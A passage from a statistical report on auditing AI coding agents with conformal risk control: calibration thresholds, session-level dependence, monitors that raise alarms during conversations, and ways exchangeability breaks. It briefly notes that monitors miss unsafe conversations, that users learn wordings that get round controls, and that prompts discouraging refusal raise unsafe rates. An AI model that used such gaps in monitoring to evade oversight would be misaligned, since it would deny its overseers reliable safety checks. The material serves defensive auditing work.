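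The calibration may also have had little to do with the zero. If the accepted program comes from the group that passed the tests and the analyser, it can't be bad according to those checks, whatever the threshold. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't control failures that the supplied tests miss, and leaves held-out tests to future work. The 34 per cent figure is probably the most useful finding for an auditor, because it shows that meeting a limit on security warnings may be a poor guide to whether the accepted code works.

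*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn Then Test to decide which tasks a model should refuse. Its system, CodeRefuser, controls only correctness. It measures a task's risk as the probability that three randomly chosen attempts all fail. For example, if 16 of 64 attempts are correct, this probability is C(48, 3)/C(64, 3), or about 42 per cent.

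CodeRefuser has no trusted tests for a new task, so it can't measure that risk directly. Instead, it asks the model for 64 programs and 64 test inputs, discards inputs that seem invalid, and groups the programs by their outputs. It uses agreement among the programs as the score, because a model that produces many different answers probably can't solve the task.

The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, with 60 per cent of the tasks for calibration, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. On average, CodeRefuser's share of justified refusals was 26.5 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method. With Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP, CodeRefuser met the limit by refusing about 30 per cent of tasks, whereas meeting it with a score based on the model's word probabilities meant refusing over 80 per cent. This supports running the programs to get a risk score, even though it takes more computing.

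The guarantee is weaker than Zhou and colleagues describe. They write that once the system admits a task, the risk of failure is below α with high confidence, but their formula gives refused tasks a risk of zero and averages over all tasks. A system that admitted half its tasks and failed on 40 per cent of those would have an average risk of 20 per cent and would meet the limit. They also check the guarantee by counting individual tasks, and find that more than 90 per cent have a risk below α. But Learn Then Test guarantees that the average risk will be below α for at least 90 per cent of calibration samples, and this guarantee doesn't cover individual tasks.

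They also calibrated the system on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, and report no significant decline. The share of justified refusals was similar or higher for three of the four models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder it fell from 73 to 41 per cent with the version of the score that had done best.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also applies Learn Then Test. Its system, RisCoSet, removes the uncertain parts of a program and limits how often the remainder can't be completed into a correct program. In tests with three models on three benchmarks, it removed up to 24.5 per cent less code than the best competitor at the same risk level. Like CodeRefuser, it controls only correctness. It is also less relevant to an audit of executed programs, because someone has to fill in the gaps before the code can run. Its binomial p-values include a factor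 of about 2.7 that Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out for 0/1 losses. Dropping that factor would probably let RisCoSet keep slightly more code.

### Perspt

The Perspt software library implements conformal risk control for AI agents that make changes without asking for approval each time. The source file *conformal.rs* in perspt_sdk documents how to set the acceptance threshold from the deployment's own ledger, much like Zhang and Kang's idea of calibrating on recent logs.

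Each calibration entry records a validator's score and whether the accepted change later turned out to be unsafe. In Perspt, a higher score means a safer change, so the library looks for the lowest threshold at which (accepted unsafe changes + 1)/(n + 1) is within a chosen budget. One of its built-in tests has eight entries. Three are unsafe, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the five safe ones score 0.6 or higher. With a budget of 20 per cent, the threshold must exclude all three unsafe changes, because accepting even one would give 2/9, or 22 per cent. The library therefore sets the threshold at 0.3 and accepts only changes that score higher.

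The budget limits accepted unsafe changes as a share of all entries, not as a share of accepted changes. The labels come from undone changes and regressions (new faults in code that used to work), so they may miss a vulnerability that nobody has noticed. The code comments also describe the labels as outcomes of accepted changes, so a ledger built this way may contain little information about changes the system rejected.

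Perspt compares recent scores with the calibration scores and marks the calibration as stale if their distributions differ too much. With 100 scores in each group, this happens when the share of scores at or below some value differs by more than about 19 percentage points. Perspt then withdraws the guarantee and moves the threshold halfway towards 1, from 0.3 to 0.65 in the example. It sends high-risk code changes for approval but still accepts low-risk ones above the new threshold, recording them as uncertified. The comparison can't detect when code changes become more dangerous but their scores stay the same.

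## What counts as one observation when outcomes come turn by turn?

So far, each logged program has counted as one observation. But coding agents usually work in sessions, where a user asks for a feature, then a fix, then another change. Zhang and Kang suggest using "per-turn violation indicators" as calibration scores for chatbots, which also respond turn by turn. An auditor who did the same for coding agents could get 1,000 log entries from 50 sessions of 20 turns. But those 1,000 labels may carry only as much information as about 150 independent ones, and they don't satisfy the assumption behind the conformal threshold.

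### Labelling a turn

A per-turn violation indicator is a safety label that equals 1 if the model broke a rule in that turn and 0 if it didn't. In a chatbot conversation, a turn is usually a user's message and the model's reply. For coding agents, the auditor has to choose a definition. *PRECEPT* (2026), a paper on making coding agents more secure, defines a session as one conversation, which may cover several tasks, and a turn as one call to the model together with the tool calls it makes. By that definition, one user request can take many turns.

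Tests, analysers, model judges and experts can assign the labels, but a judge or expert often has to read the earlier turns as well. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted three-turn conversations in which a user plans to treat a serious illness without a doctor. A later question about a drug's usual dose looks harmless unless the judge knows about that plan. The researchers therefore showed their judge, GPT-4o, the whole conversation up to each reply. On a sample of 1,200 replies, its labels matched those agreed by two physicians 94.3 per cent of the time.

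Asking the same judge to rate an answer again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one answer by one model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

The auditor also has to decide whether a label covers the whole program or only the latest change. Suppose the agent introduces a vulnerability in turn 3 of a 20-turn session and removes it in turn 11. If the auditor tests the whole program after every turn, turns 3 to 10 all get a 1, and the unsafe rate is 40 per cent, which measures how long users are exposed to the fault. If the label covers only what the agent changed, turn 3 alone gets a 1, and the rate falls to 5 per cent because it now measures how often the agent introduces a fault.

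### Why turns from one session resemble each other

Turns in a session share a user, a task and a code base, and some users, tasks and code bases are riskier than others. The model also reads its own earlier output, so one mistake can lead to more.

Both effects may be present in the medical conversations. When the first reply was not fully safe, the second was unsafe 88 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent after a safe first reply. These figures pool eight models, and a bad first reply is a sign of a worse model, which explains some of the difference. The unsafe rate also varied by turn (26 per cent in the first, 63 per cent in the second and 53 per cent in the third), so even turns from the same session were not exchangeable.

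Coding agents also repeat mistakes because they imitate the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 programming tasks, each set in two versions of a real C or C++ project. Similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure in one version than in the other. With the less secure code, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The gap was much smaller when the agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones.

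When the researchers asked agents to explain their vulnerable solutions, in 76.5 per cent of cases the agents said they had followed other code. The experiment varied what was already in the project, not what the agent had written earlier in the session. But an agent that writes a vulnerable function in turn 3 will find it in the project in turn 10, so agents probably also follow their own vulnerable code within a session.

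*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a more general effect, called self-conditioning, in which models make more errors when their context contains their own past errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier research found that self-conditioning disappears when models reason before answering. Those experiments used simple lookups and sums, so they don't rule out repeated mistakes in long coding sessions.

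Reasoning models can also miss a requirement when a task is spread over several turns. In one example from *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), OpenAI's o3 included a check for overly large messages when it received the task in one turn, but omitted it when the task came in several.

When turns within a session are correlated, the conformal test can exceed its error limit. Suppose that every turn is unsafe in 2 per cent of sessions and safe in the rest, and that sessions are independent. An auditor pools 1,000 turns from 50 sessions and sets α = 0.001, so the log passes only if every turn is safe, which happens 36 per cent of the time. The first turn of a new session is unsafe 2 per cent of the time, so the probability that the log passes and that turn is unsafe is 0.73 per cent, about seven times the limit of 0.1 per cent.

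Zhang and Kang mention dependence in Claude Code's debugging sessions and in multi-turn web browsing, but still propose using the per-turn indicators in ordinary split conformal prediction.

### How much information 1,000 turns contain

The usual measure of dependence here is the within-session correlation ρ, the correlation between the labels of two different turns from the same session. If a share p of turns are unsafe and one turn of a session is unsafe, another turn from that session is unsafe with probability

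p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 1 per cent and ρ = 0.3, this is about 31 per cent.

For a session of m turns, the variance of the unsafe share is

p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent turns. The part in brackets, called the design effect, comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of turns, each adding a covariance of ρp(1 − p). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this correction to safety tests built from families of similar prompts. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 50 sessions of 20 turns with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 turns have an effective sample size of 1,000/6.7, or about 149.

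Longer sessions add little information, because a session of any length is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent turns, which is 3.3 here. Fifty sessions are therefore equivalent to at most 167 independent turns. The auditor would do as well by labelling one turn from each of 149 sessions, which takes about a seventh of the labels.

If 20 of the 1,000 turns are unsafe, the exact binomial formula for independent labels gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 2.9 per cent on the per-turn unsafe rate. Scaling the counts down to three unsafe turns in 149, to account for dependence between turns, raises the bound to about 5.1 per cent. This correction is rough because the binomial formula is not exact for dependent labels.

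Few direct measurements of ρ exist for coding sessions. Jamil and Schmitt's counts give a correlation of about 0.32 between a first reply that was not fully safe and an unsafe second reply, again pooled over models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs of the same coding problems. Turns in a session usually differ more than repeated runs do, so their correlation may be lower.

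An auditor can estimate ρ from the log only if the log contains violations. If it has none, the safest choice is to count each session as one observation. After 50 independent sessions without a violation, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5.8 per cent of sessions in general contain one. If sessions are equally long, the same bound holds for the per-turn rate. Treating the 1,000 turns as independent would give a per-turn bound of 0.3 per cent.

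### Three different risks

An auditor might want to know the share of all turns that are unsafe, the chance that a session contains at least one unsafe turn, or the chance that the next turn in an ongoing session is unsafe. The table gives all three for sessions of 20 turns with a per-turn unsafe rate of 1 per cent. The middle column assumes that each session has its own unsafe rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

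| | Independent turns | Correlation of 0.3 | Violations fill whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of all turns | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Any violation in 20 turns | 18% | 5.6% | 1% |
| Next turn, if the only turn so far was unsafe | 1% | 31% | 100% |
| Next turn, after ten safe turns | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |

The 18 per cent is 1 − 0.99²⁰. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the general limits for a similar problem, false alarms in systems that monitor AI agents. If each of n turns has probability p of a violation, the chance of at least one is between p and np, which is 1 to 20 per cent here. Labelling more turns gives a better estimate of p but doesn't narrow this range. To narrow it, the auditor needs to know which turns belong to the same session.

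*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a published disclosure with the same ambiguity. A developer reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling several responses to each. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that can cause a failure. The published counts are not enough to calculate the share of responses that fail.

Even the per-turn rate has two versions when sessions differ in length. Suppose 90 sessions have five turns each and an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, while ten sessions have 100 turns each and a rate of 5 per cent. About 3.8 per cent of all turns are unsafe, but a random turn from a randomly chosen session is unsafe only 1.4 per cent of the time.

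### Conformal methods for sessions

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extends conformal prediction to grouped data, such as several measurements from each patient. Its simplest valid method draws one observation at random from each group. For an audit, this means drawing one random turn per session. If the sessions are exchangeable, the sampled turns are exchangeable with a random turn from a new session, so the ordinary conformal test applies with n equal to the number of sessions.

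This method requires the auditor to label only 50 turns, although labeling a turn may mean reading the ones before it. However, another random draw could give a different verdict. Dunn and colleagues therefore also proposed drawing many subsamples and averaging the p-values, but they could prove only that this keeps the error rate below 2α.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, improved that limit to α under a slightly stronger assumption about group sizes. They also introduced hierarchical conformal prediction, which uses every observation but gives each group the same total weight. With G sessions in the log, each session has weight 1/(G+1), divided equally among its turns. The remaining 1/(G+1) is for the new session and counts as if it were unsafe. For safety labels, the log passes if

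(sum of the sessions' unsafe shares + 1)/(G + 1) ≤ α

With 50 sessions and α = 0.05, the shares of unsafe turns in each session can add up to at most 1.55. If every session has 20 turns, that allows 31 unsafe turns in 1,000. The invalid test that pools all the turns would allow 49.

The proof resembles the one for single programs. Let S be the sum of the unsafe shares of all 51 sessions, including the new one. By exchangeability, each session is equally likely to be the new one, so a random turn from the new session is unsafe with average probability S/51. No session's share can be more than 1, so the log can pass only if S/51 is at most α. The probability that the log passes and the new turn is unsafe is therefore at most α.

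Lee and colleagues also assume that the observations within each group are exchangeable, but turns within a session often aren't. This proof doesn't need that assumption because the new turn is chosen at random. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a particular position, such as the tenth turn.

The researchers compared the methods in simulations with graded scores and a target coverage of 80 per cent. With 50 calibration groups of five, hierarchical conformal prediction covered 81.3 per cent of new observations and one draw per group covered 80.5 per cent. Coverage varied more for the single draw, with a standard deviation across 500 trials of nearly 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the hierarchical method. Another of Dunn and colleagues' methods omits the correction for the new group, much as Zhang and Kang's formula omits the n+1. With only ten calibration groups, Dunn and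 colleagues' method covered 76.6 per cent.

To limit the chance of any violation in a session, the auditor can label each session 1 if any of its turns was unsafe and 0 otherwise. Dependence between turns then doesn't matter, because each session counts as one observation.

| Method, for 50 sessions of 20 turns | What α = 0.05 limits | The log passes with at most |
|---|---|---|
| One random turn per session | a random turn of a new session | 1 unsafe turn among the 50 drawn |
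| Hierarchical conformal prediction | a random turn of a new session | 31 unsafe turns among all 1,000 |
| One label per session | any violation in a new session | 1 session with a violation |

As with single programs, all three limit the joint probability that the log passes and the new outcome is unsafe. They need at least 19 sessions at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01, however many turns each session has.

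Sessions can also depend on each other. If one developer opens ten sessions on the same faulty project, the developer may be a better unit than the session. But counting by developer leaves fewer observations. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent safe units for calibration, and certifying a false-alarm rate of even 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes 29.

### The next turn of a session under way

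None of these methods uses what has already happened in the new session. Dunn and colleagues considered using only the earlier observations from the same group, but a session would need 19 labelled turns before this could give a useful answer at α = 0.05.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines the early observations with data from other groups. For a session that has reached turn 10, the method keeps the logged sessions with more than ten turns and removes one at random from the calibration data. It then treats the current session as if it had the removed session's length and gives the missing turns infinite scores, which makes the current session comparable with the complete ones.

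The guarantee requires turns within a session to be independent draws from that session's own distribution, and a session's length to be unrelated to how risky it is. Coding sessions are likely to violate both conditions, because agents reuse their code and difficult tasks take more turns.

An auditor can avoid these conditions by matching sessions on their history. To assess turn 11 of a session with ten safe turns, they take every logged session that also began with ten safe turns and had an eleventh, and use the eleventh-turn labels. Applying the same selection rule to every session keeps the selected ones exchangeable, but it leaves fewer sessions to use. If 30 of the 50 sessions qualify, α can't be below 1/31, or 3.2 per cent.

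Researchers have also built systems that act during a conversation. *Conf-Guard* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when to halt the conversation, and *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) predicts whether and when it will become unsafe.

### One cut-off for a whole conversation

A company that monitors every turn needs a cut-off that accounts for repeated checking. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe turns and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 64 per cent of safe 20-turn conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calibrating on whole conversations.

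Their monitor scores the risk of the output so far at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed cut-off. A safe conversation therefore causes a false alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the cut-off. To limit false alarms on average, the researchers apply conformal risk control to the safe conversations in the calibration data. Because the loss only records whether a conversation causes a false alarm, this is the same as split conformal prediction with each conversation's highest risk score as its calibration score. With 99 safe conversations and a limit of 5 per cent, the cut-off is the 95th smallest of these scores. A second version uses an upper confidence bound to keep the false-alarm rate within the limit with high probability.

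They tested the monitors on three datasets:

- **MATH** contains mathematical problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved them step by step, and a separate model estimated whether each step was correct.
- **Anthropic Red Teaming** contains multi-turn conversations in which people tried to make a model behave harmfully. The safety classifier Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn.
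- **FineHarm** contains single-turn exchanges. A classifier trained on this dataset scored the reply as the model wrote it, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word).

False alarms stayed within the chosen limits for both versions on all three datasets. Power, the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor catches, was close to 100 per cent on FineHarm but stayed below 80 per cent on the red-teaming conversations, whatever the permitted false-alarm rate. Calibration can't fix a score that doesn't separate safe conversations from unsafe ones. Power also fell on MATH when Mistral's own word probabilities replaced the separate model, from over 90 per cent to around 50 at a false-alarm limit of about 30 per cent.

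The researchers measured delay as the share of the output the model had produced before a correct alarm. On MATH, both versions of the simple monitor raised the alarm about halfway through. They were compared with e-valuators, which use a sequential hypothesis test and a separately trained model for each step. The e-valuators caught more wrong answers in some settings, but raised the alarm later. The simple monitors also raised it earlier on the other two datasets, although an e-valuator had the highest power on the red-teaming conversations.

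These results are encouraging for a method that needs only one number, but just one dataset has multi-turn conversations and none has code. Limiting false alarms also doesn't limit how many unsafe sessions the monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues can limit misses by calibrating on unsafe conversations instead, but this causes more false alarms. An auditor would then need at least 19 unsafe sessions to limit misses to 5 per cent, and finding them could require a very large log. A single cut-off also doesn't adjust for any tendency for scores to rise as sessions get longer.

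### The time to the first violation

An any-violation label doesn't distinguish a session that goes wrong in turn 2 from one that goes wrong in turn 19. Recording when the first violation occurs keeps that information and converts a series of 0/1 labels into a graded score. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) developed this idea for repeated responses to a single prompt.

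The time to unsafe sampling, T, is the number of responses a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. T is also defined when responses depend on each other, for example when an attacker adjusts the prompt after each failure. The method allows any dependence within a sequence of responses, provided the prompts are independent draws from one distribution.

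Rare failures may not appear before the testing budget runs out. If the first 100 responses are safe and testing stops, the researchers know only that T is greater than 100. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical studies have the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) counts dialogues that are still safe after ten turns as censored.

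Davidov and colleagues require the stopping point to be independent of T, given the prompt. They can ensure this by choosing the number of responses before generating any. Stopping early because the first responses look safe would violate the condition.

Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict, for each prompt, how early the first unsafe response might come.
2. Choose a testing budget for each prompt in a second, calibration set, then generate and label the responses.
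3. Estimate how often T falls below the predicted bound, giving extra weight to prompts that were unlikely to get enough budget to check it.
4. Adjust the predictions until the estimated error rate is at most α.

This gives a lower bound on T for a new prompt. A bound of 50 means that the first 49 responses should all be safe. For all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, the bounds should hold for at least a fraction 1 − α of prompts, minus a margin for sampling error.

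The main experiment used 99,442 prompts designed to test for toxic language, a small Llama model and about 30 million responses labelled by a classifier. The target was 90 per cent coverage, and the version that optimised the testing budget came close to it at every budget. Uncalibrated predictions were too cautious, and a simple random allocation gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The margin for sampling error would be a problem for a short coding log. Even with the most favourable weights, the formula gives a margin of 32 percentage points for 200 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 8,400 prompts. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so a company can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume 90 per cent of those bounds hold.

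### Applying the idea to coding sessions

For a coding session, T can be the turn in which the agent first introduces a vulnerability. Suppose a log of 200 sessions looks like this, and that sessions without a violation end only after turns 5, 10 and 20:

| Turns | Sessions at the start | First violation in these turns | Ended without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 200 | 6 | 60 |
| 6–10 | 134 | 8 | 50 |
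| 11–20 | 76 | 9 | 67 |

In total, 23 sessions, or 11.5 per cent, have a violation. This is the right estimate for sessions of the length that users currently choose. It underestimates the risk in a full 20-turn session if the 110 shorter safe sessions could have had a violation later.

The standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage safely:

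(1 − 6/200) × (1 − 8/134) × (1 − 9/76) = 0.804

The estimated chance of a violation within 20 turns is therefore 19.6 per cent. This assumes that sessions which ended early would have been as risky as those that continued. The estimate is probably too high if they ended early because the tasks were easy, but it may be too low if users gave up on sessions that were going badly.

The auditor can avoid this problem by running test sessions of a fixed length, with tasks and user messages written in advance. Suppose they run 99 sessions of 20 turns, and 12 have a violation. With one label per session, the log fails at α = 0.05, which allows only four violations. But if the five earliest violations come in turns 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12, the conformal threshold for T is the fifth earliest, turn 12, and a new session has at most a 5 per cent chance of a violation before that turn. The 87 censored sessions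 don't affect the result, because they were all still safe after turn 12.

The company could use this result to require a review after turn 11. For a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05, it would use the second-earliest violation instead and review after turn 4. Both limits apply to new sessions exchangeable with the scripted ones, but real users may behave differently.

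## When are past logs exchangeable with future use?

An auditor who uses May's programs to make a claim about June's assumes that a June program could equally well have appeared in May's log. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends mostly on what the company, its users and the model's provider do between the two months.

As Angelopoulos and colleagues recount, Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s behaves as if someone had picked an unsafe rate at random once and then generated every label independently at that rate. For a model in long-term use, assuming that safety labels are exchangeable is therefore close to assuming that the unsafe rate is unknown but doesn't change. The table lists what usually has to stay the same for the unsafe rate to stay constant.

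| | Can vary | Likely to break exchangeability |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the provider sends a fixed share of requests to each of two versions in both months | the provider replaces the model on 1 June |
| Settings | each request gets a random temperature, drawn the same way in both months | the provider compresses the model to save memory |
| Tools | the agent uses different tools for different tasks | the agent gains access to the network |
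| Labelling rule | reviewers take turns at random | the analyser's maker adds new rules |
| Tasks | the prompts differ but come from the same mix | web applications rise from 10 to 40 per cent of requests |
| Users | new users resemble the old ones | a public guide teaches users to get round the controls |

Only the scores have to be exchangeable. Suppose the model writes data scripts and web applications, and 4 per cent of each are unsafe. Users can then switch from one to the other without affecting a threshold based on safety labels, but the switch could invalidate a threshold based on peak memory, because scripts and web applications use different amounts. The switch would also matter for safety labels if an auditor made separate claims about crashes and vulnerabilities, and the two kinds of program failed in different ways.

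Outputs can be exchangeable even when they influence later ones. The textbook's example is Pólya's urn, a container of marbles in two colours. After each draw, the marble goes back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one "unsafe" marble and 19 "safe" ones, the chance of drawing unsafe, safe, safe is 1/20 × 19/21 × 20/22, and the chance of drawing safe, safe, unsafe is 19/20 × 20/21 × 1/22. Both are 4.1 per cent. Reordering any sequence of draws leaves its probability unchanged, so the draws are exchangeable although each unsafe draw makes later ones more likely. This is because every earlier draw has equal influence. A coding agent that mainly copies its most recent code would not produce exchangeable labels.

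### New models and new settings

Suppose 2 per cent of the May model's programs are unsafe. A log of 200 of them then passes the conformal test at α = 0.05 about 99.3 per cent of the time. In June, the provider releases a version with an unsafe rate of 8 per cent. The chance that the May log passes and the next program is unsafe is 0.993 × 0.08, or 7.9 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit. If the labels are independent, a rise of d percentage points in the unsafe rate can push this chance at most d points above the limit. Any change in the rate breaks exchangeability, but the limit still holds if the rate falls.

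The model's behaviour can also change without a new version, because providers adjust how they run a model to save memory or time. *SafeStart* (2026) studied language models that send each piece of text through a few of their many specialised components, called experts. In one model, cutting the number of active experts from eight to two raised the share of unsafe replies to plainly worded harmful requests from 1.27 to 31.57 per cent, as measured by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. With four experts, the share was 2.54 per cent.

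The size of that jump is doubtful. A second classifier found a rise of only about 1.5 percentage points, and the paper counts 67 of the 147 replies that changed from safe to unsafe as degenerate, which probably means garbled text. An audit that used Llama Guard's labels would lose exchangeability whether the model had become dangerous or had just started producing garbled text, but the company would need to know which had happened. These were chat requests, so the numbers don't carry over to code.

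*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) is the most direct study of this problem for conformal prediction. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the trained model and the tasks fixed and varied quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with less precision, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. Three levels of precision and four temperatures gave 12 configurations.

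They tested eight small models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, on four multiple-choice and classification benchmarks. For each question, conformal prediction returned a set of answers that should contain the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time. They calibrated a threshold under each configuration and applied it to a model running at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The table shows coverage, the share of questions for which the set contained the correct answer, averaged over the eight models. The MobileActions row is calculated from the results for each model.

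| Benchmark | Same configuration | Different configuration, average | Different configuration, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

The last column averages each model's worst result. The lowest coverage for a single model on MMLU-Pro was 0.443. The mismatched sets were also misleadingly small. On MMLU-Pro, sets contained about seven answers on average when the configurations matched, but only two or three in the worst mismatches.

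Temperature probably explains most of the failures. The score was high when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so few correct answers get a very low one, and a threshold calibrated at that temperature is too low for a model running at 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser argue that either temperature or quantisation can cause failures when the other is fixed. But their averages for a fixed running temperature include thresholds calibrated at other temperatures, so these averages don't isolate the effect of quantisation.

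The effect also varied in direction. On DBpedia-14, average coverage under a mismatch ranged from 0.795 for one model to 0.946 for another. The paper offers no way to predict which models will lose coverage.

The models in these tests didn't write code or any other text. Changing the temperature only rescaled the probabilities of fixed answers. The results are therefore most relevant to a risk score based on a coding model's own confidence, because a cut-off on that score could fail even if the programs stayed equally safe. Safety labels from running the programs would change only if the new settings led the model to write different code, which is plausible but wasn't tested.

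Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested pooling the calibration data from all 12 configurations. This is valid if future requests come from the same mixture, but coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 0.686 when the model ran under a single configuration. Calibrating each configuration separately and using the highest threshold restored coverage to about 0.92, with sets only slightly larger than under matched calibration. A more complex method for inferring the configuration from the model's outputs gave even larger sets.

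For safety labels, using the highest threshold means every configuration's log has to pass. At α = 0.05, each log needs at least 19 entries, so 12 configurations would need at least 228. The company may find it easier to keep the settings fixed and record them in the certificate.

### New tasks, adapting users and the audit itself

A change in the mix of requests can raise the unsafe rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose 90 per cent of May's requests are for data scripts, of which 2 per cent are unsafe, and the rest are for web applications, of which 20 per cent are unsafe. The overall rate is 3.8 per cent. If web applications grow to 40 per cent of requests in June and the rate for each kind of task stays the same, the overall rate rises to 9.2 per cent. An auditor who expects such a change can report the two rates separately, and the company can combine them using its forecast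 of June's mix.

Users also learn from what the model does. A developer whose request fails may rephrase it, and colleagues may copy the wording that worked. An attacker deliberately tries different instructions until the agent runs a forbidden command, then reuses the one that succeeded. Later prompts then depend on earlier outcomes, and we can learn little about them from a log of ordinary requests. *SafeStart* shows how much wording can matter. With all eight experts active, the unsafe share was 1.27 per cent for plainly worded requests, but 9.96 per cent when the prompt discouraged the model from refusing.

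Passing an audit can also change the rate of unsafe programs. Suppose 3 per cent of programs are unsafe, so a log of 200 programs passes the audit about 92 per cent of the time. After a pass, the company stops reviewing network commands, and the unsafe rate rises to 9 per cent. The chance that the log passes and the next program is unsafe is about 8.3 per cent.

Changing the system only after a failed audit is less of a problem. The conformal guarantee limits the chance that a system passes the audit and then produces an unsafe output, so it still holds if the company repairs the system after a failure but leaves it alone after a pass. The repaired system needs a new log, though. If developers find nine unsafe programs, add an instruction to prevent each fault and rerun the same 200 tasks, they may well get a perfect result. That result would be weak evidence about new tasks, because the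 developers wrote the instructions to fit the old ones.

### Benchmark samples and real logs

Zhang and Kang allow benchmark samples as well as recent logs for calibration. The benchmarks they used, HumanEval and MBPP, come with tests, which makes labelling much easier than for users' programs. But the benchmark problems are not a random sample of real requests, which may involve changing a payment system spread over hundreds of files.

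Benchmark experiments can hide this weakness. If researchers split a benchmark at random into calibration and test problems, the two sets are exchangeable by construction, so a correct conformal method will have the promised coverage. This result shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not whether the assumption holds for a company's users.

Zhou and colleagues address the objection that assuming independent draws from one distribution is too strong in practice. They answer that their refusal rules transfer well from one dataset to another, but their datasets were again MBPP and HumanEval, which resemble each other far more than either resembles a large code base.

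Benchmarks are better for detecting changes in the system. If the company runs the same tasks before and after an update, the mix of tasks can't explain a difference in the unsafe rate. *SafeStart* used this design and also reran the unchanged model with the prompts in a new order. Only two labels changed, one in each direction, so random variation couldn't explain the 147 replies that became unsafe with two experts. An auditor could use a benchmark to check the model for changes, and use a recent log to estimate the unsafe rate in actual use.

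### Logs that contain only the survivors

Real logs have their own problem, because the company's controls affect which programs get a label. Suppose the model writes 10,000 programs in a month and a filter blocks 1,000 of them. The auditor labels only programs that ran:

| | Programs | Unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Blocked | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 480 | 4.8% |

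The log accurately describes the programs that passed the filter. It can also support a claim about the programs that pass next month if the model, the requests and the filter stay the same, but not a claim about the model's unfiltered output. If the company removed the filter because the logged unsafe rate was only 2 per cent, the rate would rise to 4.8 per cent. When reviewers look only at programs that raised a security alert, the log overstates the model's unsafe rate if, as is probable, those programs are riskier than average.

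The simplest remedy is to run a random sample of all the programs, including blocked ones, in a sandbox. This requires the company to store the blocked programs as well. A sample of 200 would contain about ten unsafe programs on average.

Alternatively, the auditor can label the two groups at different rates and correct for it. Suppose each program that ran has a 2 per cent chance of being labelled and each blocked program has a 20 per cent chance. The auditor labels 180 programs that ran, of which four are unsafe, and 200 blocked ones, of which 60 are unsafe. Without a correction, the unsafe rate appears to be 64/380, or 17 per cent. The correction divides each program by its chance of being labelled, so a labelled program that ran stands for 50 programs and a labelled blocked one stands for five:

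(4 × 50 + 60 × 5) / (180 × 50 + 200 × 5) = 500/10,000 = 5%

This estimate is close to the true 4.8 per cent, but it depends heavily on the four unsafe programs that ran. It would have been 4 per cent if the auditor had found two such programs, and 6 per cent if the auditor had found six. The method also fails if blocked programs have no chance of being labelled, because weighting cannot correct for a group with no labels.

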